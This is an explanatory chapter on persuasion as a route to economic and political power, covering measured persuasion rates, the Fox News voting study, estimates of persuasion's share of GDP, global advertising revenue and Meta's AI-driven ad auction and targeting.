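# Persuasion and control of information as a route to economic and political power

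## What persuasion is and how its effects are measured

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force or payment. Firms persuade people to buy, candidates persuade them to vote, charities persuade them to give, and governments persuade them to accept their rule. Information reaches people through channels such as television stations, newspapers, schoolbooks, search engines, social media feeds and chatbots (AI systems that converse in text or speech). Whoever controls a channel can gain money or political power by selling access to its audience or by using it to favour a product or party.

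People have long disagreed about how much power persuasion gives those who use it. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) trace the dispute to the 1920s in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence. Walter Lippmann, and later John Kenneth Galbraith, thought that people with political or economic power could easily manipulate citizens and consumers. George Stigler and Anthony Downs replied that even self-interested messages carry information and may make markets and elections work better. The dispute is partly about the size of the effects, which researchers can measure.

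### Attention as the scarce good

In an attention economy, information is plentiful, and firms and politicians compete for people's scarce attention. The reasoning behind the term comes from Herbert Simon's 1971 lecture *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Simon compared information to his neighbours' pet rabbits, which bred until rabbits were plentiful and lettuce was scarce. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage, along with Simon's point that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. For example, someone who buys a newspaper pays the cover price and also spends time reading it.

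Organisations often overlook how much people can read. Simon gave the example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines couldn't keep up with incoming messages during busy periods in world affairs. The ministry bought much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the minister could read the extra output. Simon's remedy was filtering, because he thought a good information system should pass on less than it takes in.

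Simon had managers in mind, not advertisers or politicians. He left the political and economic implications of his lecture for others to explore, according to Anthony Oettinger's summary, which Caulfield (2018) quotes in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*. The economist Martin Shubik, a discussant at the same session, began to explore them by wondering what the first demagogue would do with a television network that gave him his audience's reactions almost instantly. People who can't read everything must let somebody or something choose for them, and the chooser gains influence over what they know.

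### Persuasion and other kinds of influence

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of influence. Maria eats lunch in the canteen at work. Today it serves beef stew and lentil stew, and the manager wants to sell more of the lentil stew.

- Information: a card lists the ingredients and price of each dish.
- Persuasion: a poster by the till praises the lentil stew.
- Manipulation, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement: the manager tells Maria that the beef has run out, when it hasn't.
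- Payment: the manager takes two euros off the lentils.
- Coercion: Maria's employer threatens to punish anyone who orders beef.

Maria may end up eating lentils in all five cases, so we can't tell them apart by counting plates. The cases can also overlap. DellaVigna and Gentzkow define a persuasive communication as a message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. They exclude payment and coercion but include both informative and uninformative messages, so the ingredients card counts as persuasion if the manager put it up to sell lentils.

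The false remark about the beef counts too, since it is a message. A study that measures only votes or purchases therefore doesn't distinguish people who heard a good argument from people who believed a lie. Manipulation also doesn't require a lie. Caulfield reports Shubik's observation that one can swindle unwary investors by giving them detailed accounts and footnotes they don't understand.

### Attitudes, preferences and values

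Influence can also change a person's attitudes, preferences or, more deeply, values. An attitude is a view of a particular policy, person or product, such as Maria's view that the canteen's lentil stew is bland. A preference is what she would choose from the options available, such as the beef today. A value is a lasting standard by which she judges many things, for instance that the suffering of animals matters a great deal.

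A free spoonful might change Maria's attitude to the stew. If the beef looked dry that day, she might prefer the stew without changing her attitude to it. A change in how much weight she gives to animal suffering would affect not only her lunch but also her shoes and her vote on a farming law, and it would persist when she changed jobs. It is also harder to observe, because a record of what Maria orders doesn't show why she ordered it.

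Economists make a related distinction when they model persuasion. In what DellaVigna and Gentzkow call belief-based models, a message changes what the receiver thinks is true. In preference-based models, it changes behaviour independently of beliefs, as an advertisement might by making a drink feel glamorous. Persuasive messages can't leave the receiver worse off in a simple belief-based model with one rational receiver, but economists have no such assurance when a message works through emotion or alters what the receiver wants.

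Some evidence favours the belief-based account, at least for groceries. On that account, an advertisement should have less effect on people who have already tried the product, because they have little left to learn about it. Daniel Ackerberg matched households' purchases of a new yogurt to the television advertisements they had seen. For households that had never tried the yogurt, one more advertisement a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut. For households that had already bought it, the effect was a fifth as large, and Ackerberg could not distinguish it from zero.

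### The persuasion rate

Studies of persuasion count votes, loans, donations and yogurts, so their raw results are hard to compare. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put them on a common footing with the persuasion rate, the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who received a message and were not already persuaded:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate, in per cent.
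- T is the treatment group, which had more access to the message, and C is the control group.
- yT and yC are the shares of each group that did what the sender wanted.
- eT and eC are the shares of each group that actually received the message. This is exposure.
- y0 is the share that would have done it with no message at all. Researchers rarely observe y0 and usually put yC in its place.

Suppose a new television station favours a party, and the party's vote share is one percentage point higher where people can watch it. Exposure is 20 points higher there, and 51% of people would have voted for the party anyway. Then f = 100 × 0.01/0.20 × 1/0.49, or about 10%. Among 1,000 people, this means 200 more watch the station, 98 of whom would not otherwise have voted for the party. The station brings in 10 extra votes, about 10% of those 98.

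The formula assumes that each group's behaviour equals y0 plus the newly persuaded, who are a fixed fraction f of the people exposed and not yet convinced. Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's and rearranging gives f. The result depends heavily on exposure. If the share watching the station had been only five points higher in the treatment group than in the control group, the same one-point gain would imply a rate of about 41%.

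The rates below come from the survey. The rates for vote shares use a version of the formula that also accounts for changes in turnout, so the simple formula will not reproduce them.

| Message | Outcome | Treatment | Control | Extra exposure | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Turnout | 47.2% | 44.8% | 27.9 points | 15.6% |
| Mailed cards, New Haven, 1998 | Turnout | 42.8% | 42.2% | 100 points (assumed) | 1.0% |
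| Free *Washington Post* subscription, Virginia, 2005 | Democratic vote share | 67.2% | 56.0% | 94.0 points | 19.5% |
| Independent station NTV, Russia, 1999 | Vote share of anti-Putin parties | 17.0% | 10.7% | 47.0 points | 7.7% |
| Fox News on cable, United States, 2000 | Republican vote share | 56.4% | 56.0% | 3.7 points | 11.6% |

The *Post* subscription changed votes 28 times as much as Fox News did, but the two persuasion rates differ by less than a factor of two. This is because nearly everyone in the subscription group got the newspaper, while few people in the Fox News group watched the channel.

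DellaVigna and Gentzkow treat the persuasion rate as an average that varies with the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and what people believed beforehand. When they don't know how many people read a mailing, they assume that every recipient did, which makes the estimated rate a lower bound.

### Why researchers need experiments

The formula gives a sensible answer only if the two groups would have behaved alike without the message. Viewers and non-viewers seldom meet that condition, because people choose what to watch. In a 2000–2001 survey, 37.5% of people who had recently watched Fox News called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. The survey doesn't show whether the channel made viewers more likely to become Republicans, Republicans were more likely to watch it, or both.

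In advertising, the sender's choices create the same problem. Firms decide when and where to advertise with sales in mind, so sales and advertising can rise together even if the advertisements have no effect. Studies that correlate the two often find large effects, but experiments have produced less favorable results. Between 1962 and 1964 the brewer Anheuser-Busch set different advertising levels in different markets, found that sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, and cut its advertising spending in most places.

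The cleanest way to isolate a message's effect is a randomised experiment, in which the researcher uses chance to decide who gets the message. Even then, the effect can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In a trial with more than one and a half million Yahoo users, people assigned to see a retailer's advertisements bought 3% more, a difference that chance alone could have produced. The newspaper experiment in Virginia also calls for some caution, because other households given the right-leaning *Washington Times* shifted their votes towards the Democrats as well, though not by a statistically significant amount.

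Researchers cannot randomly assign television stations or governments, so they look for natural experiments, situations in which chance or history exposed some people to them and not others.

### Fox News and the 2000 election

*The Fox News Effect*, by DellaVigna and Kaplan, uses the uneven spread of Fox News across American cable systems as a natural experiment. Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative channel in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable systems in about 20% of the towns studied carried it. Most towns had a single cable company with room for a limited number of channels, so access depended partly on when that company had signed with Fox. AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered the channel in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%.

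The study covers 9,256 towns in 28 states. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 5.9 points in towns with Fox News and by 7.1 points in towns without it. But the towns with Fox News were larger and more urban, and had far more channels, so DellaVigna and Kaplan adjusted for population, education, income and the size of the cable system, and compared towns within the same area. Fox News raised the Republican share by 0.4 points in the comparison within congressional districts and by 0.7 points in the comparison within counties.

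They then ran placebo tests, which looked for an effect in years before the channel could have had one. Towns that had Fox News in 2000 had not moved towards the Republicans between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. This makes it unlikely that Fox went where voters were already turning right. The channel also raised the Republican vote by about 0.7 percentage points in Senate races that it barely covered, which suggests a general shift in outlook and not just a liking for George W. Bush.

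The persuasion rate is much less certain than the shift in votes, because it depends on who counts as a viewer. If a viewer is anyone who recalled watching in the past week, Fox News persuaded 3 to 8% of its non-Republican audience. If viewers are only those who watched for at least a full half-hour in the week they kept a viewing diary, the audience is smaller and the rate rises to 11 to 28%.

The result also depends on which towns are included and how they are weighted. An earlier draft of the study found no effect. It gave a village the same weight as a city, covered fewer states and included towns with unreliable data. DellaVigna and Kaplan reasonably defend the later choices by arguing that weighting by votes describes the average voter. Without the weights, however, the estimate within districts falls to 0.14 points and is no longer statistically significant, while the estimate within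 counties is still 0.4 points.

This shift is small compared with the average swing of 3.5 points to the Republicans in the towns studied. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it amounted to about 200,000 votes nationwide. If Florida voters responded as those in the sample did, it amounted to about 10,800 votes in that state, more than Bush's official margin of 537.

### Percentage points and standard deviations

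Most effects in the following chapters are measured in one of two units. One is the percentage point, which measures the difference between two percentages or between two scores on a scale from 0 to 100. If a party's vote share rises from 50% to 51%, it has gained one percentage point, although its share has grown by 2%.

A standard deviation measures how much people, or towns, differ from one another, so it can be used to compare effects on different scales. Across the towns in the Fox News study, the change in the Republican share between 1996 and 2000 had a standard deviation of about 4 points. An effect of 0.4 points is therefore a tenth of a standard deviation, and 0.7 points is about a sixth. On a bell-shaped distribution, someone in the middle who moved up a tenth of a standard deviation would pass about 4% of the others. But the same shift in points looks larger in standard deviations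 when the members of a population are much alike.

### From a single effect to total influence

Many experiments measure their outcome within hours or weeks of the message, and the effect may not last. Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded a campaign for governor in Texas to start its television advertising early in some randomly chosen markets and late in others, and polled voters every day. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe the effects on the candidates' popularity as strong but short-lived. People may forget a message, or they may learn that its source is slanted and discount it. If viewers learned to discount Fox News, its effect should have shrunk over time, but DellaVigna and Kaplan found no decline by 2004. They could not rule out that the effect persisted because the audience was growing.

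Total influence therefore depends on how many people are exposed, how much each person's view changes, how long the change lasts and whether a rival responds. Suppose the invented television station now operates in a country of 10 million voters. It reaches 2 million people, of whom 980,000 don't yet support the party, and persuades about 100,000 of those. If half of them return to their earlier view before election day, 50,000 votes remain, and a rival station of equal reach and skill could cancel those too. Door-to-door canvassing has a higher persuasion rate than Fox News on the broad definition of a viewer, but canvassers have to visit each home, while a cable channel reaches millions of homes at once.

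There is less evidence on how competing messages change a message's effect. In the Fox News study, every ten additional cable channels in a town reduced Fox News's effect on the vote by 0.13 to 0.19 points. Competing messages may have weakened its influence, or people with more channels may have watched less Fox News. CNN and the broadcast networks' news were available in all the towns, which gives some support to the second explanation.

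## How large the persuasion industry is

Estimates of persuasion's share of economic activity range from about 1% to about 30%. The low figure covers only what firms pay for advertising, while the high figure covers the working time of everyone whose job involves persuading others, including managers, teachers and shop assistants as well as lawyers and press officers.

### One quarter of GDP

The economists Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer made the broadest estimate in a 1995 article called "One Quarter of GDP is Persuasion". They took the US government's table of employed people by occupation and guessed how much of each job consists of persuading others. Lawyers and judges got a weight of 1, managers and teachers 0.75, and police officers 0.5. Multiplying the number of workers by the weight gives the equivalent number of full-time persuaders, so 15.38 million managers count as 11.53 million.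 The Australian economist Gerry Antioch, in *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century* (2013), reprints the whole calculation. These are its main lines:

| Occupation, 1993 | Weight | Workers (millions) | Full-time persuaders (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, administrators and managers | 0.75 | 15.38 | 11.53 |
| Sales staff, excluding cashiers | 0.75 | 11.66 | 8.75 |
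| Teachers and professors | 0.75 | 5.17 | 3.88 |
| Health assessment and treatment | 0.5 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Lawyers and judges | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Police and detectives | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Public relations specialists | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Other occupations with a weight | 0.25 to 1 | 6.86 | 4.43 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 75.74 | 0 |
| All workers | | 119.31 | 31.33 |

Persuaders made up 31.33 million of 119.31 million workers, or 26%. McCloskey, in *Hayekian Liberalism Expressed in Speech Made Us Rich and Free* (2019), calls their work "sweet talk", meaning changing minds rather than giving orders or passing on facts. Her definition includes much that most people wouldn't call an industry, such as a nurse coaxing a patient to keep taking his blood-pressure medicine. It also includes professional listeners such as judges and loan officers, so when a lawyer pleads before a judge, the estimate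 counts both.

Antioch applied the same weights to later tables and got 29% for 2003 and 30% for 2009. Most of that rise came between 1993 and 2003, when the government changed its list of occupations. The 2003 table replaced the 100,000 actors and directors of 1993 with 2.1 million artists, musicians, producers and directors, all with a weight of 1. This change alone produced about half of the increase. Health workers, whose number in the table more than doubled, account for another third. Antioch preferred to compare 2003 with 2009, and between those years the share rose by less than one percentage point. McCloskey's recount, based on the occupations of 2005, again came to about a quarter.

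### From jobs to GDP

A share of jobs isn't a share of GDP, because GDP also includes profits, rent and interest. Antioch therefore did a second sum. Labour received about 60% of US national income, and he supposed that persuasion earned between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining 40%:

- labour: 30% × 60% = 18% of GDP
- capital: 20 to 25% × 40% = 8 to 10% of GDP
- total: 26 to 28% of GDP

His suggested catchphrase, "30 per cent of GDP is persuasion", rounds this up. He argues that national accounts may miss some of the value of brand names and trademarks, which could make up the difference. For the sum to reach 30%, persuasion would have to account for 30% of capital income. The labour part has better support, although it assumes that persuaders earn average pay. Managers earn more, so McCloskey expects weighting workers by salary to raise the result.

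She also checked her estimate using industry output. She guessed how much of each industry's output was persuasion (80% for the management of companies, 40% for art and entertainment, 20% for renting and leasing property) and arrived at about 17% of GDP in 2004. She thinks this "squares crudely" with her count of occupations. The two figures are close if the quarter refers to labour income, since labour income is 60% of GDP and a quarter of that is 15%. But in that case, persuasion makes up a quarter of GDP only if one also credits it with a substantial share of profits.

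All these figures are based on guesses, as McCloskey acknowledges, and the totals depend mostly on a few large occupations. Managers and sales staff account for 65% of the persuaders in the 1993 table. If they spent half their time persuading people instead of three-quarters, the total would fall from 26% to about 21%. Removing every lawyer and judge would lower it by less than one percentage point. McCloskey's later count gave teachers, police and health workers lower weights than the original did. With the original weights, her result for 2005 rises to 28.4%. She suggests that researchers could replace the guesses by shadowing managers or riding along in squad cars and listening.

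Better weights would still measure time spent on persuasion, not its influence. A car salesman who talks to ten customers counts the same whether he sells ten cars or none.

### Advertising revenue

Advertising is much easier to count, because the companies that sell it publish accounts. WPP Media (2025), the media-buying arm of the advertising group WPP, put worldwide advertising revenue in 2025 at $1.14 trillion, excluding US political advertising. Six months later, WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) predicted growth of 8.9% in 2026, to $1.3 trillion. The two totals are inconsistent with that growth rate, since adding 8.9% to $1.14 trillion gives only $1.24 trillion.

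The parts of the forecast give a more exact total. MediaCat's *AI gold rush powering advertising's growth, says WPP Media* (2026) lists $720.2 billion for advertising around content such as television and social media, $199.6 billion for commerce advertising, nearly all of it space that retailers sell to brands on their own sites, and $57.5 billion for billboards and other outdoor advertising. Search makes up the remaining 21.8%, according to The Media Leader's *WPP Media upgrades growth forecast despite macro headwinds* (2026). The first three parts total $977.3 billion, or 78.2% of the forecast, so the whole is about $1.25 trillion. Dividing by 1.089 gives a revised 2025 base of about $1.15 trillion. WPP Media evidently raised its 2025 figure a little and rounded its 2026 forecast up.

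Other forecasters draw the boundaries of advertising differently. The research firm WARC expects spending of $1.34 trillion in 2026, according to a press release published by Podnews, *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). The agency group Dentsu expected $1.06 trillion in its *Global Ad Spend Forecasts* (2026), and its latest revision, reported in advertising.gr's *Dentsu* (2026), implies about $1.09 trillion. WARC's total is higher than WPP Media's, but its figure for social media is lower, at $394.6 billion against $465.2 billion. WPP and Dentsu also earn their revenue from advertisers, which gives them a reason to describe the market as thriving.

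World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so advertising is about 1% of it on any of these counts. WPP Media expects the share in 2026 to be the highest since 1999, above the peak of the dot-com boom. It attributes much of the growth to AI, because AI companies advertise heavily and other advertisers use AI to run their campaigns more efficiently.

Advertising spending per person varies widely between countries. WARC forecasts that it will be $1,395 in the United States in 2026, or nearly $4 a day, compared with $935 in the United Kingdom, $170 in China and $13 in India.

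### Who receives the money

A few companies receive most advertising revenue. Outside China, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Amazon receive 57.6% of it by WPP Media's count and 59.7%, or $659.6 billion, by WARC's. Including China, the five largest sellers, Google, Meta, ByteDance, Amazon and Alibaba, hold 58% of the market. The 25 largest hold 75%, as AdExchanger (2026) reports.

Six of the ten largest sellers of advertising are Chinese, and none of the ten is a traditional media company. Disney, the highest-ranked traditional media company, is eleventh. Newspapers and broadcasters once sold advertisers access to audiences they had gathered with their own journalism and programmes. Most advertising money now goes to companies that run search engines, shops and social media feeds.

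Advertising revenue is still becoming more concentrated in the United States. The research firm Madison and Wall estimates that Google, Meta and Amazon took 56% of it in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. These companies also make more of the decisions about ad campaigns. In an automated campaign, the advertiser supplies a goal and some material, and the platform uses software to decide who sees which ads and how to divide the budget. Such campaigns grew from 2% of US advertising spending in 2023 to roughly 12%, and Madison and Wall projects 27% by 2030.

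Advertising also pays for much of the development of AI. WPP Media's *2026 Global Midyear Forecast* (2026) finds that all the AI companies it compares, except OpenAI and Anthropic, had advertising revenue in 2025. OpenAI has since begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. WPP Media expects advertisements in chatbots and AI-written search results to bring in $5.1 billion in 2026, or 0.4% of the advertising market, and more than $100 billion by 2030. The 2030 figure is highly speculative because there is almost no history of such advertising from which to project.

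### Political advertising and overlapping counts

Political advertising is small compared with commercial advertising, and it contributes far less to funding the channels through which candidates reach voters. In June 2026 WPP Media forecast $12.4 billion of political advertising for that year's US midterm elections. MediaPost's *WPP Upgrades Global Ad Outlook* (2025) reports that an earlier WPP forecast, of $12.3 billion, was 6.2% above the total for the previous midterms. The United States accounts for about 40% of world advertising revenue, or some $500 billion a year, so commercial advertisers there spend about as much in nine days as WPP Media forecast for the entire midterms.

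The $12.4 billion can be added to WPP Media's world total without double counting, because that total excludes US political advertising. Adding other figures can count the same money twice. If a technology company gives money to a political committee and the committee buys television spots, the same dollars count as both a corporate political donation and political advertising. If a brand pays an influencer for a post and then pays Instagram to show it to more people, only the second payment is Instagram's advertising revenue, but an estimate of influencer marketing might include both.

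Advertising totals also leave out lobbyists' fees and press officers' salaries. The occupational count includes their work and that of the managers who buy advertisements and the sales staff who sell them. It therefore overlaps with every narrower count, and adding advertising's 1% to McCloskey and Klamer's quarter would count some work twice. Public relations specialists make up about one in 750 workers in the 1993 table, so even a large error in counting them would hardly change the broad estimate.

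### Why spending is a poor measure of effect

Advertisers pay for the effect they expect, which may differ from the effect they get. McCloskey tells a story about Vance Packard, who expected to lose his friends in advertising after his 1957 book *The Hidden Persuaders* attacked the business as manipulation. Instead, they were delighted. One told him that clients used to doubt whether advertising worked, and "Now they think it's magic." McCloskey takes advertising's small share of GDP as evidence that it has no such power, because anyone who had it could make an unlimited fortune. Her argument counts against only the most extreme claims, since advertising can be worth buying even if people can resist it.

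Rivals can also cancel out each other's efforts. In "Persuasion as a Contest" (2009), which Antioch summarises, Stergios Skaperdas and Samarth Vaidya observe that much persuasion takes place between adversaries, as in political campaigns, advertising, lawsuits and lobbying. Each side hires more consultants, lawyers and economists in response to the other, without necessarily improving its chances. Lobbying campaigns with very different budgets can also have similar chances of success.

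A simple model shows how the cancelling works. Suppose two candidates for mayor compete only through advertisements, and each one's chance of winning equals her share of the total spending:

p = a/(a + b)

Here a is what she spends and b is what her rival spends. If both spend $1 million, each has a 50% chance. If she doubles her spending, her chance rises to 67%. If her rival then doubles his, both are back at 50%, but the advertising industry has earned twice as much.

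A candidate who cuts spending alone is more likely to lose, so both keep spending until another dollar adds less than a dollar to their expected winnings. If winning is worth V to each of them, each spends V/4. For an office worth $8 million, each spends $2 million, and together they spend half the value of the prize. They would have had the same chances if they had agreed to spend $1,000 each.

In this model, spending depends on the value of winning, not on how easily voters change their minds. If both candidates' advertisements became twice as persuasive, the doubling would cancel out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, and both candidates would spend the same amount as before. One therefore could not infer from their budgets alone how easily voters are persuaded.

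Competing persuasion campaigns seldom cancel each other out completely. Two breweries that advertise may take no customers from each other and still lead people to drink more beer. Spending can also understate influence when one side controls the channel, because a party that owns the only television station in a region doesn't have to outbid rivals for airtime.

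## Meta's advertising business: how attention becomes revenue

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Most people use these apps without paying, and advertisers pay to reach them. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion (97.6%) came from advertising. This advertising revenue was about 17% of the worldwide total. In December 2025, an average of 3.58 billion people used at least one of the apps each day, so Meta earned about $55 in advertising revenue per daily user over the year, or 15 cents a day.

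Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, although its daily users had increased by only 3%, to 3.64 billion (Meta, 2026). It showed 10% more advertisements and charged 14% more for each. Prices had also risen in the second quarter, which Susan Li, the finance chief, attributed to better-performing advertisements, the state of the economy and exchange rates (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). Meta can make an advertisement perform better by choosing more carefully who sees it.

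### From the advertiser's goal to the screen

Suppose a small company that sells walking boots online wants to advertise on Instagram. According to Facebook's developer documentation, its main choices are the result to aim for, how to bid, the budget, and the event that triggers a charge, such as a click or a single display of the advertisement (an impression). The boot company wants purchases and will pay up to $20 for each.

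Meta then has to find people who are likely to buy boots. It records what people watch, like and click on in its own apps, and it receives data from other companies. Many online shops install Meta's pixel, a piece of code that sends Meta data on what visitors look at and buy. If Maria browses hiking maps on a shop's website, Meta may have a record of it before she next opens Instagram.

European law restricts combining data in this way. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making EU users either accept the practice or pay for an ad-free subscription, according to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*. Meta and the Commission have since agreed on changes to a version with less personalised ads.

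When Maria opens Instagram, tens of millions of ads could fill the next space on her screen. A system called Andromeda narrows them to several thousand, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Crushed Q2 Ad Revenue*. Other models predict how likely Maria is to respond to each remaining ad, and an auction decides which one she sees. If she buys what the ad is selling, a tracking pixel on the seller's website reports the sale to Meta. Meta can use that report, or the fact that she scrolled past, to improve later predictions.

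Facebook told advertisers in *Understanding Liquidity* (2019) that its models predict better when they have more information. This gives Meta a reason to collect as much data as it can, and gives a platform with billions of users an advantage over a small one.

### The auction

The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Facebook's guide to bidding gives this rule for scoring each advertisement:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + user value

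- The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a purchase.
- The estimated action rate is the probability that showing the advertisement to this person will lead to that result.
- User value is a score for the advertisement's quality. It depends on people's positive and negative reactions, their experience after clicking and how often they have already seen the advertisement.

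Suppose the boot company competes with a company that sells rucksacks, and both advertisements have a user value of zero:

| Advertiser | Bid per purchase | Predicted response | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots | $20 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Rucksacks | $12 | 2% | 0.24 |

The rucksack company wins, although it bid $8 less, because Maria is twice as likely to buy from it. If people liked the boot advertisement enough to give it a user value of 0.05, its total would rise to 0.25 and it would win.

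Better predictions make each advertising space more valuable. Suppose several boot sellers and several guitar sellers each bid $20 per sale. Half the users have a 2% chance of buying boots when they see a boot advertisement and no interest in guitars, and the other half are the reverse. If Meta can't tell the two groups apart, any advertisement has a 1% chance of producing a sale, so showing it is worth 20 cents. If Meta can tell them apart, the chance rises to 2% and the value to 40 cents. Advertisers still pay $20 per sale, but they make twice as many sales, so Meta earns twice as much from the same number of advertisements.

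The bid and the predicted response favor any advertisement that gets people to act, whether it informs them well or exploits a weakness. Only the user value counts against an advertisement that works but annoys or disappoints people.

### What AI has changed

Meta told investors in July 2026 that advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $75 billion a year through Advantage+, its set of tools for automated campaigns in which AI chooses the audience. That is nearly a third of Meta's advertising revenue at that quarter's rate.

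AI also helps make the advertisements. Meta's tools can produce pictures and variations of an existing advertisement, and more than 9 million small businesses use at least one of these tools. Meta is adding software that uses the results of earlier advertisements to guide the next ones. An advertiser can therefore try many versions and keep the ones that sell, without knowing why they work.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now also help choose advertisements. Meta's older system scored every possible advertisement separately. A new one, called Meta Generative Recommender, uses the content of advertisements together with a user's preferences to predict the best match. A language model also identifies the subject and tone of every public post in Instagram's feed and in Reels, its short-video section. Meta is developing models that would choose both posts and advertisements,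 so one system could determine most of what a user sees.

Meta credits improvements to its models with 8.3% more clicks on ads and 15.7% more conversions (purchases or other actions that advertisers want) on Facebook. An early trial of language models on Instagram raised one kind of conversion by 1%. Meta presented these figures to investors without explaining how it measured them.

Conversations with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, are a newer source of data. In October 2025, Meta announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* that it would use them to personalise posts and advertisements from 16 December. Someone who asks the chatbot about hiking might later see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or political views to choose advertisements. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the United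 Kingdom or South Korea.

People often tell a chatbot what they want and why, which Meta would otherwise have to infer from their clicks. In 2026 Meta introduced an incognito mode for conversations, and it says that even Meta cannot see them.

### What advertisers buy

Advertisers pay Meta for purchases, but some of those customers would have bought anyway. If someone has already decided to buy a pair of boots, the seller gains nothing when she clicks on an advertisement for them first. Meta's prediction models can make this problem worse, because the people most likely to buy after seeing an advertisement include many who would have bought without it.

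A randomised experiment can separate the two kinds of customer, but it may have to be enormous. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao, in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), analysed 25 online experiments by American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of people. In the typical experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the return on ad spending was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser could not have distinguished a campaign that lost half the money spent on it from one that made a 50% profit.

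This is difficult because individual purchases vary far more than an advertisement could change them. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advertising campaign costs 14 cents per person. People spend an average of $7 at the shop during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, and the shop keeps half of each sale as profit before advertising costs. It therefore needs 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even and 35 cents to earn a 25% return.

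A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2 × (2.8 × s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of purchases and d is the difference to be detected. The factor of 2.8 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish 35 cents of extra sales from none, the shop needs 720,000 people in each group. To distinguish a 25% return from breaking even, a difference of 7 cents, it needs 18 million in each, and few shops could run an experiment that large.

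### When the experiment is missing

Advertisers who haven't run an experiment often estimate an advertisement's effect by comparing people who saw it with similar people who didn't. Gordon, Zettelmeyer, Bhargava and colleagues tested this approach in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), using 15 Facebook experiments that randomly assigned who could see an advertisement. They then ignored the control group and tried to estimate the effect by statistical adjustment. The adjusted estimates often differed greatly from the experimental ones, usually by being too high.

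Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the test on 663 experiments in *Close Enough?* (2023), with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. One method used machine learning to adjust for differences between users, and the other compared users who had a similar probability of seeing the advertisement. The table gives the median increase each method attributed to the advertising:

| Outcome | Experiment | Machine learning | Matching similar users |
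|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A company that relied on the machine-learning estimate would think its advertisements were almost five times as effective at producing sales as they really were. Most advertisers have much less information than Gordon and his colleagues did. The 15.7% increase in conversions that Meta claims may likewise have come from its models getting better at finding people who would have bought anyway.

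The experiments show that advertising on Facebook can raise sales. Whether a 5% increase is worth it depends on what the ads cost and how much the company sold before.

Established brands seem to gain less from television. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman studied 288 brands of packaged goods in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021). They compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar shoppers saw different amounts of advertising. For the median brand, doubling its advertising would raise sales by about 1%. More than 80% of the brands lost money on the last dollar they spent, and only about a third made a profit on their television advertising as a whole.

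Those results don't apply equally to new products. Most shoppers already know the big brands, and Ackerberg's study of yogurt also found little effect on households that had tried the product. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, reports an experiment at eBay that found a similar pattern in search advertising. When eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, nearly all the visitors who would have clicked on them came through the free search results instead. Its other search advertisements did attract new and occasional customers, but eBay spent most of the money reaching regular customers who didn't need them.

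### Why small sellers value the data

A small boot company has few regular customers and is unlikely to reach new ones through national television ads. It can benefit more from using data to find the few people who want its boots.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), by Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and colleagues, tested this in a study of more than 70,000 advertisers. The team included Meta researchers and two of the economists behind the television study. Their experiments compared ads shown to people likely to buy, based on data from advertisers' own websites and apps, with ads shown to people likely to click. Without the website and app data, the median cost of gaining one additional customer rose by roughly a third. Small advertisers lost more than large ones.

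This is stronger evidence than a count of purchases, because the experiments estimated how many customers the advertisements added. It doesn't show that the data benefit society by the same amount, since some of those customers might otherwise have bought from a rival.

The data are also valuable to Meta. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated in February 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

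### How much use people regret

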